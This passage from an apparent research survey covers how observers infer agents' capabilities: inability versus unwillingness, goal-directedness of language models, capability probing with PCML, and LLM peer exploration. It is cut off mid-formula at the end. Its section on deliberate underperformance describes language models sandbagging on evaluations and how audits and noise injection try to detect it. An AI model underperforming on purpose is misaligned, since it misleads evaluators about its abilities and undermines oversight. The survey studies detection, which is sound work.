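Without help, the models seemed worst at cognitive tasks. Giving them correct prerequisites removed 54% of their errors on these tasks and lifted the tasks to second place. Most of the spatial and temporal errors remained, which suggests that the models really are weak at those tasks. Supplying only the most useful prerequisite gave 84% of the total gain. This was rarely the prerequisite that the models found hardest, so an observer who corrected the hardest one would often have chosen the wrong one.

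The wrong answers made all 12 models worse at perception and spatial tasks, as expected, but surprisingly made 10 of the 12 better at cognitive tasks. Some of the gain from correct prerequisites may therefore come from having the problem laid out in steps, whether or not the steps are right. Comparing correct answers with wrong ones, as well as with no help, gives a better idea of how much the content of the answers matters.

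The same approach should work for a team whose members pass finished work from one to the next. In the film example, the Assistant already had the correct table and still failed, so the error was its own. If WebSurfer had retrieved the wrong table, the observer could supply the right one and run the Assistant again. But Hu and colleagues tested single models, and a teammate's help isn't always an answer that someone can paste into a prompt. Two agents who negotiate or carry a sofa together respond to each other continuously, so the observer has no finished input to replace.

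Teammates also affect each other through the state of their shared environment, which the observer can sometimes reset. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents repair a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair started from a correct version of the program, but only 36.5% when it started from the version left by earlier repairs. The higher figure is closer to an agent's ability to fix a bug, and the lower one is what a user would get if nobody corrected the program between repairs.

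### Abilities that only the group has

A and B can collect an item of level 0.8 together, but neither can do so alone. Crediting either with the ability would overstate it, and leaving it off the list would miss something the team can reliably do. One way to look for such cases is to subtract the solo results from the joint one:

$$m_{AB}=v(AB)-v(A)-v(B).$$

This term is $1-0-0=1$ for the 0.8 item and $1-1-1=-1$ for the 0.3 item, which either agent could collect. Jiang and colleagues use a general version of this term to measure a set of agents' joint contribution.

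A positive result doesn't show that the pair is special. The 0.8 item needs two agents only because their combined levels have to reach a threshold, and A could collect it with any partner of level 0.4 or more. The most useful entry is therefore conditional: "A can help collect items of level 0.8 if its partner's level is at least 0.4". This covers the observed pair and also applies to partners A has never met.

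An ability belongs to the group when the members' individual abilities don't predict it. Suppose A and B collect the 0.8 item in 18 of 20 attempts because they have learned to load in the same step. C has the same level as B, but A and C succeed in only 4 of 20 because they often mistime it. C may be bad at timing in general, which the observer can check by pairing it with other agents. If C and A both do well with other agents, the difference comes from how particular agents work together. The entry should then name the members, as in "A and B can collect items of level 0.8", and anything else they rely on, such as a way to send messages.

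A team's joint result doesn't carry over when the team changes. Suppose one language model writes code and another checks it, and together they solve 90% of problems, while the writer alone solves 60% and the checker alone solves 50%. If the developer replaces the checker with a newer model, the 90% figure no longer applies and someone has to test the new pair, even if the newer model solves more problems alone.

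## Telling inability from unwillingness

An observer who has worked out which agent left a job undone still doesn't know whether that agent could have done it. An able agent that doesn't want an outcome and a willing agent that can't reach it may behave identically.

Suppose a partner in an Overcooked kitchen has three opportunities to chop and leaves the job to others each time. The observer starts with even odds that she can chop. A partner who can't chop always leaves it, and one who can leaves it with probability $q$ on each occasion, independently of the others. After three occasions,

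$$P(\text{can chop})=\frac{0.5\,q^3}{0.5\,q^3+0.5}=\frac{q^3}{1+q^3}.$$

If an able partner would leave the job 30% of the time, the probability that this one can chop falls to 2.6%. If an able partner would leave it 80% of the time, it falls only to 34%. The observations are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about preferences.

The observer can't estimate $q$ from the partner's own record, because she has never chopped. The observer could use the average for other partners who are known to be able to chop, but this partner may not resemble them. Watching her for longer doesn't fully solve the problem either. If one able partner in ten never chops while someone else is there to do it, the probability that she can chop will never fall below 9%, however often she leaves the job to others.

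### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result about this problem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each state by how much she wants to take it, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, mistakes and biases. A pair $(p,R)$ explains a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

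The observer in their proof knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every state. Even so, for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$, because a planner can produce $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. A partner who never chops might therefore want to chop more than anything but be very bad at acting on that desire.

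"Planner" here means skill at choosing actions, since the observer already knows what each action does. An observer who doesn't know whether a knife works when the partner uses it must also infer that from the same behaviour.

If people planned perfectly, watching them in enough different environments would identify their rewards, apart from harmless changes of scale. This doesn't work when their rationality is also unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict everything the person will do, so watching her in more environments would add nothing. Whatever a robot does to help her, some reward function fits her behaviour and makes the robot's shortfall in reward at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

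### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that specifies it. They construct three explanations that fit any behaviour.

| What the person wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing (every action scores 0) | Follows her policy regardless of the scores |
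| Whatever she does (1 for that action, 0 for others) | Takes the action with the highest immediate score |
| Anything except what she does (−1 for that action, 0 for others) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate score |

None of the three explanations in the table is a believable account of a person, but all are short. Any program that specifies a planner and a reward function can produce the policy with one more step, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Each explanation adds only a few lines to that shortest program, so it is among the simplest available.

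Favouring simpler explanations also doesn't separate a believable explanation from its opposite. Suppose the partner wants a clean kitchen and is fairly good at getting one. The opposite explanation reverses the sign of every reward, so that she wants a dirty kitchen, and gives her a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward function. With planner $p$, reward function $R$ and behaviour $\pi$, $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$. Both explanations therefore predict the same behaviour, and the programs that encode them are about the same length.

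Armstrong and Mindermann's last step is a conjecture that the believable explanation is more complex than the ones in the table. A believable explanation has to specify each bias in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes.

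This step faces good objections. Any explanation that generates human behaviour will be complex, so the believable one could be very complex and still be the shortest. The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could explain the universe with empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists every event in history, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

The objections are weaker against the argument from reversed signs. It isn't clear which explanation is the ordinary one and which is longer by two minus signs, because a program that picks the lowest score is as long as one that picks the highest, and "one point per dirty plate" is as long as "one point per clean plate".

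An observer who only wants to predict the partner's next move in the same kitchen doesn't need to tell inability from unwillingness, because knowing her policy is enough. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* draws a related distinction between attributing beliefs and desires to people in order to predict them and attributing preferences to them in order to satisfy those preferences. Listing capabilities is more like the second task. The observer can't tell from the partner's present policy what she would achieve if she wanted something different and tried to chop.

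### Assumptions that separate wants from abilities

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs that observation alone can't supply, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. CE-CM's assumption that the robot knows its partner's goal plays a similar role.

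One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Her call fits both explanations, even though the goals are opposite.

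Seeing Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would help. If she calls when she knows she is winning, she presumably wants the money. That inference adds an assumption about her planning, that she acts on what she knows. Reading the procedure she uses to decide would also help, but only if the observer could tell which part represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

A common assumption in research on inferring preferences is that people choose better options more often, but not always. For the choice between chopping and leaving the job, this gives

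$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more an able partner values leaving the job than doing it, and $\beta$ is how consistently she acts on her values. The 80% in the example corresponds to $\beta\Delta=1.39$ and the 30% to $\beta\Delta=-0.85$. Choices between these two options reveal only the product, so a mild dislike of chopping that she acts on consistently looks the same as a strong dislike that she acts on erratically.

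*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) deals with this by fitting $\beta$ first and then using it to infer rewards. It tests the method on simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that treating mistakes as random noise can fail because people make the same mistakes repeatedly. For example, a partner who always forgets where the chopping board is would look like someone who dislikes chopping.

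### Is it the person or the object?

A failure is easier to interpret when everyone is plainly trying. The observer then has to decide whether the person or the object caused it, and even infants seem able to do this. Gweon and Schulz (2011), in *16-Month-Olds Rationally Infer Causes of Failed Actions*, tested 83 infants with toys that differed only in colour. An experimenter pressed a button on a green toy and it played music. She put a red toy on a cloth within the infant's reach, then handed the infant either the same green toy or a yellow one. Both groups pressed the button equally often, but the toy never worked for them.

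An infant who blames herself when a toy fails should hand it to a parent, while one who blames the toy should try to get the red toy by pulling the cloth or pointing. Of the infants with the green toy, which had just worked for someone else, 64.3% turned to the parent first, compared with 21.4% of those with the yellow toy. Gweon and Schulz (2010), in *Is it me or the world?*, reported similar figures of 71% and 21%. They made the green toy fail for the infant by hiding a switch underneath that worked only on a hard surface and covering the infant's tray in felt.

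The infants with the green toy might have been less interested in getting another one, or have wanted the parent to repair it. In the second experiment of 2011, every infant therefore received the same green toy after seeing it work twice and fail twice. The only difference was how these successes and failures were divided between people.

| What the infant saw | Turned to the parent first |
|---|---|
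| One experimenter succeeded twice and failed twice | 31.6% |
| Two experimenters each succeeded once and failed once | 29.4% |
| One experimenter succeeded twice and another failed twice | 68.4% |

The toy's success rate was 50% in every condition, so the infants must have been using the pattern of results. If each press has a 1/2 chance of working, whoever presses the toy, any particular sequence of four results has a probability of 1/16. If instead one experimenter always makes it work and the other never does, and each is equally likely to be the successful one, the pattern in the last row has a probability of 1/2. That pattern therefore favours the explanation based on the person by 8 to 1. The pattern in the middle row rules out the explanation based on the person.

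This reasoning assumes that both experimenters wanted the music to play. An experimenter who only pretended to press the button would have produced the same failures as one who pressed it badly. Infants can therefore use this method to distinguish a person's inability from a faulty object, but not from unwillingness.

Bastos, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Do dogs rationally infer the causes of failed actions?*, adapted the design for dogs, replacing the toys with pet gates and seating the dog's owner behind them. In one experiment, one person opened both gates and another failed at both. In the other, two people each opened the same gate and failed at the other one. The dogs, 20 in each experiment, showed no preference for the successful person or the working gate. The data favoured random choice over a preference by about 3.5 to 1 in the first experiment and 5 to 1 in the second.

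The researchers then faced the same problem in explaining the dogs' failure. Lack of motivation seems unlikely, since every dog tried to reach its owner in every trial. But the dogs had to remember which person had done what while both moved about the room, and the owner's call may have distracted them. Bastos and colleagues say their data can't show whether dogs are unable to make the inference or the test made it too difficult.

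### Four practical checks

An observer who can change the situation can check in several ways whether a partner is unwilling or unable. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, but the reasons depend on the check.

The observer can raise the reward, for example by giving the partner extra points for chopping. Suppose the extra points would cut an able partner's chance of leaving the job undone from 80% to 10%. If she still doesn't chop, the probability that she can chop falls from 34% to about 5%. But if she doesn't care about points, she would leave the job undone 80% of the time even if she could chop, and the probability should fall only to 29%. It therefore helps to find out first what she will give up for the same points in another job.

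Infants seem to make similar inferences from the risks an agent takes. In *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022), infants aged 12 to 15 months watched an animated agent jump over trenches of varying depth to reach two goals. They learned which goal it preferred from how much danger it risked for each, although its movements were identical and it never fell. If the agent had refused to jump a deep trench, however, the reason could have been either that it didn't want the goal enough or that it doubted it could make the jump.

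The observer can also keep everyone else away from the chopping board while an order that needs chopped onions is waiting, so that the partner can't leave the chopping to them. If she chops, she was leaving the job to others by choice. If the order goes unserved, she may be unable to chop, or she may not mind losing the order. The observer should check that the change hasn't removed something she needs, such as a teammate who fetches the onions.

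Comparing how a partner handles easier and harder versions of a task can show where her difficulty begins. If she always chops mushrooms but never squash, she probably finds squash too hard, especially if she has tried it and failed. Someone who dislikes effort would also avoid squash, so the pattern is stronger evidence of inability if she willingly does other jobs that are equally tiring but need no knife. If she refuses tasks regardless of difficulty, but only when a particular teammate is present, she is more likely to be unwilling.

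Finally, the observer can vary the agent and the object, as in the infant experiments. If several willing people fail with one knife and succeed with another, the first knife is at fault. If only one person fails, and she fails with every knife, she is the more likely cause. When agents avoid a job rather than fail at it, though, replacing one changes the preferences as well as the abilities, so a new partner who chops may just enjoy it more. Changing the object can affect preferences too, since someone may refuse a blunt knife that she could have used.

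### Language models that use less than their ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance on a large task with what its performance on the parts suggests it could do. They call the extent to which it uses its abilities towards a given goal its goal-directedness:

$$GD=\frac{\text{actual score}-\text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of ability}-\text{random score}}.$$

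A value of 1 means the model uses all its relevant ability, and 0 means it does no better than choosing at random. A value above 1 means the researchers have misjudged its ability.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks, which are between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but a single reading has a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block, that is about 0.8 cm. Averaging nine readings reduces the error to about 0.27 cm, so a careful model should measure repeatedly before choosing.

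To estimate each model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added similar errors to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of the simulated towers is the score the model should reach if it measures as well in the large task as in the small one.

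Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 18 cm, and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then 0.5. If another model was worse at measuring and its simulated towers averaged only 16.5 cm, it would score 1 for the same performance. A model with limited ability can therefore score highly if it makes full use of that ability.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It took no more, and built a worse tower than it could have. No model clearly used its full ability on this task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close.

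Models that did a subtask well in isolation didn't always do it well as part of a larger task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers. When they also had to decide which towers to build, they did no better than the other models, so their goal-directedness was lower. An observer who saw only the larger task would have missed their skill at building.

The researchers also tried a version of raising the reward by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it". In a contrasting prompt, they told it that its answer didn't matter. Its score rose with encouragement and fell with discouragement, but even the encouraged model scored well below what its ability predicted. A model that responds little to encouragement may therefore still have ability that it isn't using.

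A long text can make a language model less accurate, so the lower scores might not reflect a lack of effort. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led three Gemini models through the small tasks one after another in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they tackled the whole task themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did not in some settings. This suggests that length didn't fully explain the lower scores.

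Everitt and colleagues separate effort from ability by assuming that a small task draws out more of a model's ability than a large one. If a model doesn't use its full ability on the small tasks either, the method will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. They also assume that the model can work out how the parts fit together. Otherwise a low score could reflect poor planning, which is a lack of ability. They read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though in some tasks they had to state in the prompt that a first guess might not be the best.

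Even a correct low score doesn't show why the model held back. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and measuring a block twenty times conflicts with both. In that case, the model is pursuing another goal rather than making no effort.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activations, to recover how the agent represents its surroundings and its multi-step plans. An observer can then judge whether an action made sense given those representations. If a model walks into a dead end that its activations represent as an open path, its map was wrong, and it may still be pursuing the goal. Like Alice's procedure, this depends on interpreting the internal signals correctly.

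### Deliberate underperformance

An agent may also do badly because it, or someone who controls it, wants the observer to underestimate it. AI researchers call this sandbagging. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), earlier studies found that advanced language models could follow instructions to do badly on selected tests, and that some models underperformed strategically without being told to.

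Psychologists have long used multiple-choice questions to test people suspected of faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers should do about as well as someone guessing. On 100 questions with two options each, a guesser gets 35 or fewer right only about 0.2% of the time, so a person who scores that low probably recognises the right answers and is avoiding them.

*Below-Chance Blindness* applied this idea to small language models that had been told to underperform. The models tended to choose answers by their position in the list rather than avoid the right ones. If the right answers are spread evenly, a model that always picks the second of four options will score 25%, the same as expected from guessing, so the psychologists' test would not flag it.

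*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a follow-up, examines which options a model chooses as well as how many it gets right. Shuffling the options shows whether it chooses by content or by position. A strong preference for one position is a warning sign of sandbagging, but a model that doesn't know the answers may have one too. Comparing the model's answers with those it gives under ordinary instructions would help to tell the two apart. According to the paper, however, a more sophisticated model could imitate both a weaker model's accuracy and its spread of answers.

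*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested sandbagging detection in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, training some to underperform under certain conditions and leaving the others unimpaired as decoys. The second team had to identify the underperforming models and the tasks on which they held back. *Option-Order Randomisation* reports that detection based on accuracy failed in this contest because the underperforming models imitated lower ability effectively.

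The chopping formula shows why imitation is hard to detect. If an able agent behaves exactly as an unable one would, then $q=1$ and the probability that it is able stays at 50%, however many tasks it attempts. To tell the two apart, the observer has to disrupt the imitation or look inside the agent. *Below-Chance Blindness* mentions adding random noise to the model, which has recovered hidden ability in earlier work. Noise should normally lower a model's score, so if the score rises, the earlier failures probably weren't due to a lack of ability.

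## Testing what observation leaves uncertain

Raising the reward for chopping and keeping other cooks away from the board are both probes, tests that the observer arranges. The observer can't run every possible probe, but the record of past behaviour helps in choosing among them. It shows which hypotheses about the agent still fit that behaviour and where their predictions differ.

Suppose the record shows that a foraging agent's level is at least 0.3 and below 0.6. Asking it to load an item of level 0.2 or 0.7 alone would reveal nothing new, since the result would be the same for any level in that range. Asking it to load an item of level 0.45 would cut the range in half. Five such tests, each using an item at the middle of the remaining range, would reduce the range's width from 0.3 to less than 0.01. An agent that chooses its own items may never try one that splits the range, however long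 the observer watches.

A probe is worth the time only if its result could change what the observer does. Suppose leaving a heavy box to the partner saves the robot ten minutes if she can lift it and loses thirty if she can't. At even odds, the robot should carry the box itself, because leaving it would lose ten minutes on average. A two-minute probe that settled the question would let the robot leave the box only when she can lift it, for an average net gain of three minutes. If the robot is already 95% sure that she can lift it, leaving the box gains eight minutes on average and probing first gains only seven and a half, so it should skip the probe.

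Observers that are language models also benefit from probing. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng (2025) had models work out hidden programs, formal languages and equations from examples of their behaviour. The models did better when they could also choose inputs to test. Geng then gave one model the results of another model's queries, and found that part of the benefit came from devising the queries. A log of someone else's probes may therefore be less useful to an observer than the same number of its own.

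### Asking an agent to reach a state

In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava automatically turn a record of an agent's behavior into probes. They give the agent random tasks in a simulator and record the states it passes through. A program translates these states into facts that a user would understand, such as "the monster is alive", and merges consecutive states that have the same description. Each remaining change is a candidate capability. If the monster is alive in one state and gone in the next, the candidate is "defeat the monster". The program then replaces the names of specific objects with variables, so that a description learned from one monster can cover others.

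The record rarely shows which facts a capability depends on. If the player was holding a key every time it defeated the monster, the key may be necessary or irrelevant. For each fact, the program considers three descriptions: the fact must be true beforehand, it must be false, or it doesn't matter. It picks two of these and looks for a starting state and a target for which their predictions differ. It then has the agent try to reach the target from that state. If the agent defeats the monster without the key, the program discards the description that requires one.

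A failed probe is harder to interpret. Verma and colleagues tested the method in four grid games, with some agents that searched for a solution and others that followed a hand-written policy. The policy-following agents failed many probes because the requested states weren't on their policy's route. The method correctly describes what such an agent will do with its present policy, but it misses what the agent could do if it tried another route.

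The method also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. One failure permanently eliminates every description that predicted success, which would be a mistake with a robot that lifts a box four times out of five. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) extended this work to settings where results vary by chance. Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, place that paper among methods that model an agent's individual low-level actions. They wanted instead to describe larger capabilities, such as cleaning a kitchen, that depend on how the agent plans.

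### A pessimistic and an optimistic model

Their algorithm, PCML (Probabilistic Capability Model Learning), works as follows:

1. It takes random actions in the simulator and notes which facts change. Each change, such as "the box is now held", becomes a candidate intent, a short-term aim that the agent may be able to achieve. The same change to other objects of the same kind also becomes a candidate.
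2. It gives the agent an intent and records the states in which the agent starts and finishes.
3. For each intent, it groups the starting states that have led to the same set of effects.
4. It builds two models from these groups, one pessimistic and one optimistic.
5. It searches for a sequence of intents on which the models make different predictions, and has the agent carry out that sequence 25 times from the same start.
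6. It adds the results to the record, along with any new intents they suggest, and repeats the process until time runs out or 20 probes in a row add nothing new.

The two models differ only in how they treat states that nobody has seen. If $G$ is a group of starting states with the same effects, the models expect those effects under these conditions:

$$\text{pessimistic}(G)=\bigvee_{s\in G}s,\qquad \text{optimistic}(G)=\neg\bigvee_{G'\ne G}\;\bigvee_{s\in G'}s.$$

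The symbol $\bigvee$ means "or", and $\neg$ means "not". The pessimistic model predicts the effects only in states that belong to the group, while the optimistic model predicts them in every state that doesn't belong to a different group.

Suppose the intent is to hold a box, which may be by the door, under the bed or by the window. The agent has lifted the box from beside the door and failed to lift it from under the bed, but nobody has tried lifting it from beside the window.

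| Position of the box | Record | Pessimistic model | Optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the door | Lifted | Lifted | Lifted |
| Under the bed | Not lifted | Not lifted | Not lifted |
| By the window | None | No prediction | Either result |

The models' predictions differ only for the window, so PCML places the box there. If the agent lifts the box in all 25 runs, the window joins the door's group, and both models predict success in both places. If the agent lifts it in 20 of the 25 runs, the window forms a third group, with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance that nothing changes.

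The two models resemble the conventions of assuming full ability and listing only observed successes, but PCML uses where they differ to decide what to test. It returns the pessimistic model, so in states it never visited, it is more likely to miss a capability than to overstate one.

Reaching an informative state may take several steps. For example, the agent might have to unlock a door before it can try to lift the box behind it. PCML plans these steps with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences and spends more effort on the promising ones. The simulations use the two models, so PCML doesn't have to run the agent until it has chosen a probe. A sequence scores highly if the models assign very different probabilities to the states it could lead to. One version, PCML-E, tracks those probabilities exactly. The other, PCML-S, samples individual states and rewards sequences that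 reach a state only one of the models allows.

### Surprising gaps in what agents can do

Bramblett and colleagues tested PCML on several kinds of agent. In MiniGrid, a small grid world with locked doors and lava, the agent was the language model GPT-4.1-mini. In SayCan, Llama-3.1-8B chose actions for a simulated robot with four blocks and a cup on a table. Other agents included a classical planner, a model that used pictures to stack blocks, and an Overcooked player trained with reinforcement learning. They ran the algorithm ten times on most problems and five times on MiniGrid, SayCan and Overcooked. For comparison, they learned models in the same way from random sequences of 30 intents.

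They measured error by variational distance. For each change of state that either the agent or the model produced, they took the difference between the agent's probability of producing it and the model's, then averaged these differences. If an agent fetches a key 80% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the difference for that change is 0.2.

PCML-S had a variational distance about 60% lower than random testing in MiniGrid and about 20% lower in SayCan. In Overcooked, PCML-E did better than PCML-S, with a distance 60% lower than random testing. In a block-stacking problem, random testing needed 19 times as many attempts to reach the same accuracy. The advantage over random testing was smallest with erratic agents, because a planned test is of little use if the agent rarely reaches the state being tested.

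These percentages are relative, so they don't show how accurate the models were. An error that falls from 0.5 to 0.2 is 60% lower, and so is one that falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Before scoring the models, the researchers also removed the rules describing conditions in which the agent failed to achieve its intent. The scores are therefore a better measure of how well PCML describes the conditions for success than of how well it describes the conditions for failure.

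Individual findings show more clearly what probing adds. The MiniGrid agent fetched a blue key from the south-west quadrant 80% of the time when it started in the north-west, but failed when it started near the key. An observer who saw only the successful long trips would naturally have assumed that short ones were easier. When told to go to the north-west quadrant, the agent got there only 10% of the time, and it tended to pick up a key and open a door unnecessarily.

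The SayCan robot put the green block on the yellow one in about 6% of attempts. In 40% it picked up the whole tower instead. Its vision system often mistook the yellow block for the green one when they were close together, so some of this failure was due to perception. An earlier version of PCML tried to generalise from particular objects and places to whole classes of them, as Verma and colleagues do, but its predictions were poor. The MiniGrid agent could fetch the key from some quadrants but not from others that had the same connections to their neighbours.

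Even with probing, an agent's preferences could look like limits on what it can do. The planner always placed block A on block C if C was clear, and on B otherwise. It may have been able to use B in both cases but chosen C because its tie-breaking rule favoured it. Bramblett and colleagues leave distinguishing such preferences from real constraints to future work.

### When the two models agree

Bramblett and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the observer knows the agent's capabilities once the pessimistic and optimistic models agree everywhere.

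The vocabulary must be able to express everything that affects the result. MiniGrid's vocabulary recorded only which quadrant the agent and the key occupied. A success rate of 80% from one quadrant could mean that the agent succeeds 80% of the time from every square, or that it always succeeds from 80% of the squares and never from the rest. Probes that specify only quadrants cannot distinguish these possibilities, however many are run.

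The observer must also have sampled every possible effect of every capability in every state. PCML can easily miss some effects because it searches for states where its models differ, and the models never differ about an unobserved effect in a state they both cover. For example, if the agent has a one in 20 chance of dropping the box each time it lifts it from beside the door, the chance of seeing no drops in 25 lifts is about 28%. Both models would then predict success every time, so PCML would find no difference to test there. A later theorem in the paper does not state the sampling condition, although its proof assumes that the data contain every possible change.

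The wording of Theorem 1 also seems to be wrong. Bramblett and colleagues call a model sound with respect to the data if every change it predicts is in the data, and complete if it predicts every change in the data. The theorem states that the optimistic model is sound and that the pessimistic one is both sound and complete. But the optimistic model allows the agent to lift the box from the window, which nobody has seen it do, so the model isn't sound by this definition. It is complete, as the main text and the proof in the appendix support. Someone who took "sound" to mean "safe to rely on" could record, without a test, that the agent can lift the box from the window.

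With unlimited samples and an adequate vocabulary, PCML's estimated probabilities approach the true ones. An observer can't collect that many samples, since 20 yes-or-no facts can describe over a million states. The observer would probably restrict the intents to those that matter for the job and report how many times the agent had attempted each one.

### The cost of starting again

PCML assumes that the observer can see the full state and return the simulator to any earlier state, so the observer can run the same probe 25 times from an identical start. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a restored simulation can still differ from the original if the snapshot omits part of the state.

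Probes are harder to repeat on a physical robot than in simulation. Each probe in the experiments could contain up to 20 intents, so running one 25 times could take 500 attempts. At one minute per attempt, that would take more than eight hours, plus the time someone spent putting the boxes back. A plate broken during a probe can't be restored. An observer could run the broad search in simulation and use the real robot only for a few probes whose results would change its duties. But the simulator may model the property in doubt incorrectly, such as how slippery a plate is.

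Shared environments make testing harder because the observer would have to restore the other agents to their earlier state too. A person who has seen the robot fail to lift a box will remember it and may help on the next run. The state would also need to include what each partner knew and was about to do, which multiplies the number of states to test. Bramblett and colleagues tested agents individually, so their results don't show how well the method would work in a team.

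### Agents that choose whom to ask

In a team, the observer is often one of the agents, and it can test the others by giving them work. When it gives a job to one partner, it can't use that job to learn about another, so it has to balance exploration (trying partners it knows little about) against exploitation (relying on the partner with the best record so far).

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models strike this balance. A model had to pass simple arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers. In the main setting, peer A answered correctly with probability 0.6 and peer B with probability 0.5. The model saw how often it had asked each peer and how often each had been right, and the prompt warned that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. Each model completed 30 runs of 50 rounds.

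The models tested were Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. All three tended to choose one peer in the first few rounds and stay with it, so peer A received either nearly all the questions or hardly any. They did much the same when the peers were equally good, and Qwen often gave almost every question to A even when A was right only 10% of the time. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others. Newer models, which were not tested, may behave differently.

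Early luck can explain such fixation. A simple "greedy" observer asks each peer once and then always chooses the one with the higher success rate. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that A gets its first question wrong and B gets its first one right. The observer then chooses B, the worse peer, forever, because B's success rate can never fall to zero and A's stays at zero after its single failure.

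Fifty rounds are too few to identify the better peer reliably even with an even split. After 25 questions each, the difference between the two observed rates has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{25}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{25}}=0.14.$$

By the normal approximation, A has the better record only about 76% of the time. Raising this to 95% takes about 133 questions for each peer. An observer with good judgement can therefore still end a run favouring the wrong peer. It is worse to stop collecting evidence after a handful of answers, when the observer has little reason to prefer either peer.

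### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

A standard remedy is to judge each peer by an optimistic estimate of its ability instead of its average record. The method UCB1 (from "upper confidence bound") chooses the peer with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the peer's observed success rate, $n_i$ is the number of times the observer has asked it, $t$ is the current round and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Choi and colleagues used $c=1$. The bonus shrinks as the observer asks a peer more often, and slowly grows while the peer waits.

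Suppose that at round 20 A has been right 2 times out of 4 (50%) and B 10 times out of 16 (62.5%). B has the better record, but with the bonus for uncertainty A scores 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37 and B scores 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06, so the observer asks A the next question. If A gets the next two questions wrong, its score drops to 1.05 while B's is still 1.06, and the observer returns to B.

In the experiment, UCB1 gave most questions to A while still trying B. Choi and colleagues then checked whether Qwen's trouble was in choosing a strategy or in carrying one out. They used peers with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and counted a run as stuck if the observer chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

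| How the observer chose | Runs stuck on the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Qwen, from the record | 50.0% |
| Qwen, with the UCB formula in the prompt | 23.3% |
| Qwen, with scores from a calculator | 0.0% |
| UCB1 alone | 0.0% |

Using the record alone, Qwen was no more likely to avoid the worse peer than an observer that chose a peer at random at the start and never switched. The formula helped, but Qwen used it reliably only when another program did the calculation. When the observer is a language model, ordinary code should therefore decide which peer to test.

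UCB1 is designed to get as many right answers as possible while it learns, which is a different goal from listing what every peer can do. Once B looks worse, UCB1 sends it few questions, so the estimate of B's ability stays rough. If B gets 15 of the 50 questions, the 95% margin on its success rate is about 25 percentage points either way. An observer whose main purpose is the list should spread its questions more evenly and accept more wrong answers.

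### MACE

The best peer to ask may depend on the question. Choi and colleagues therefore developed MACE (Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration), in which each agent learns when each peer is worth consulting. It describes every possible consultation by nine numbers $x$. Six measure how much the peer's current answer differs from the agent's own and from those of the whole group. The others are the peer's past usefulness, the round of discussion and a constant. The agent chooses the peer with the highest value of

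$$\hat\theta^\top x+\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

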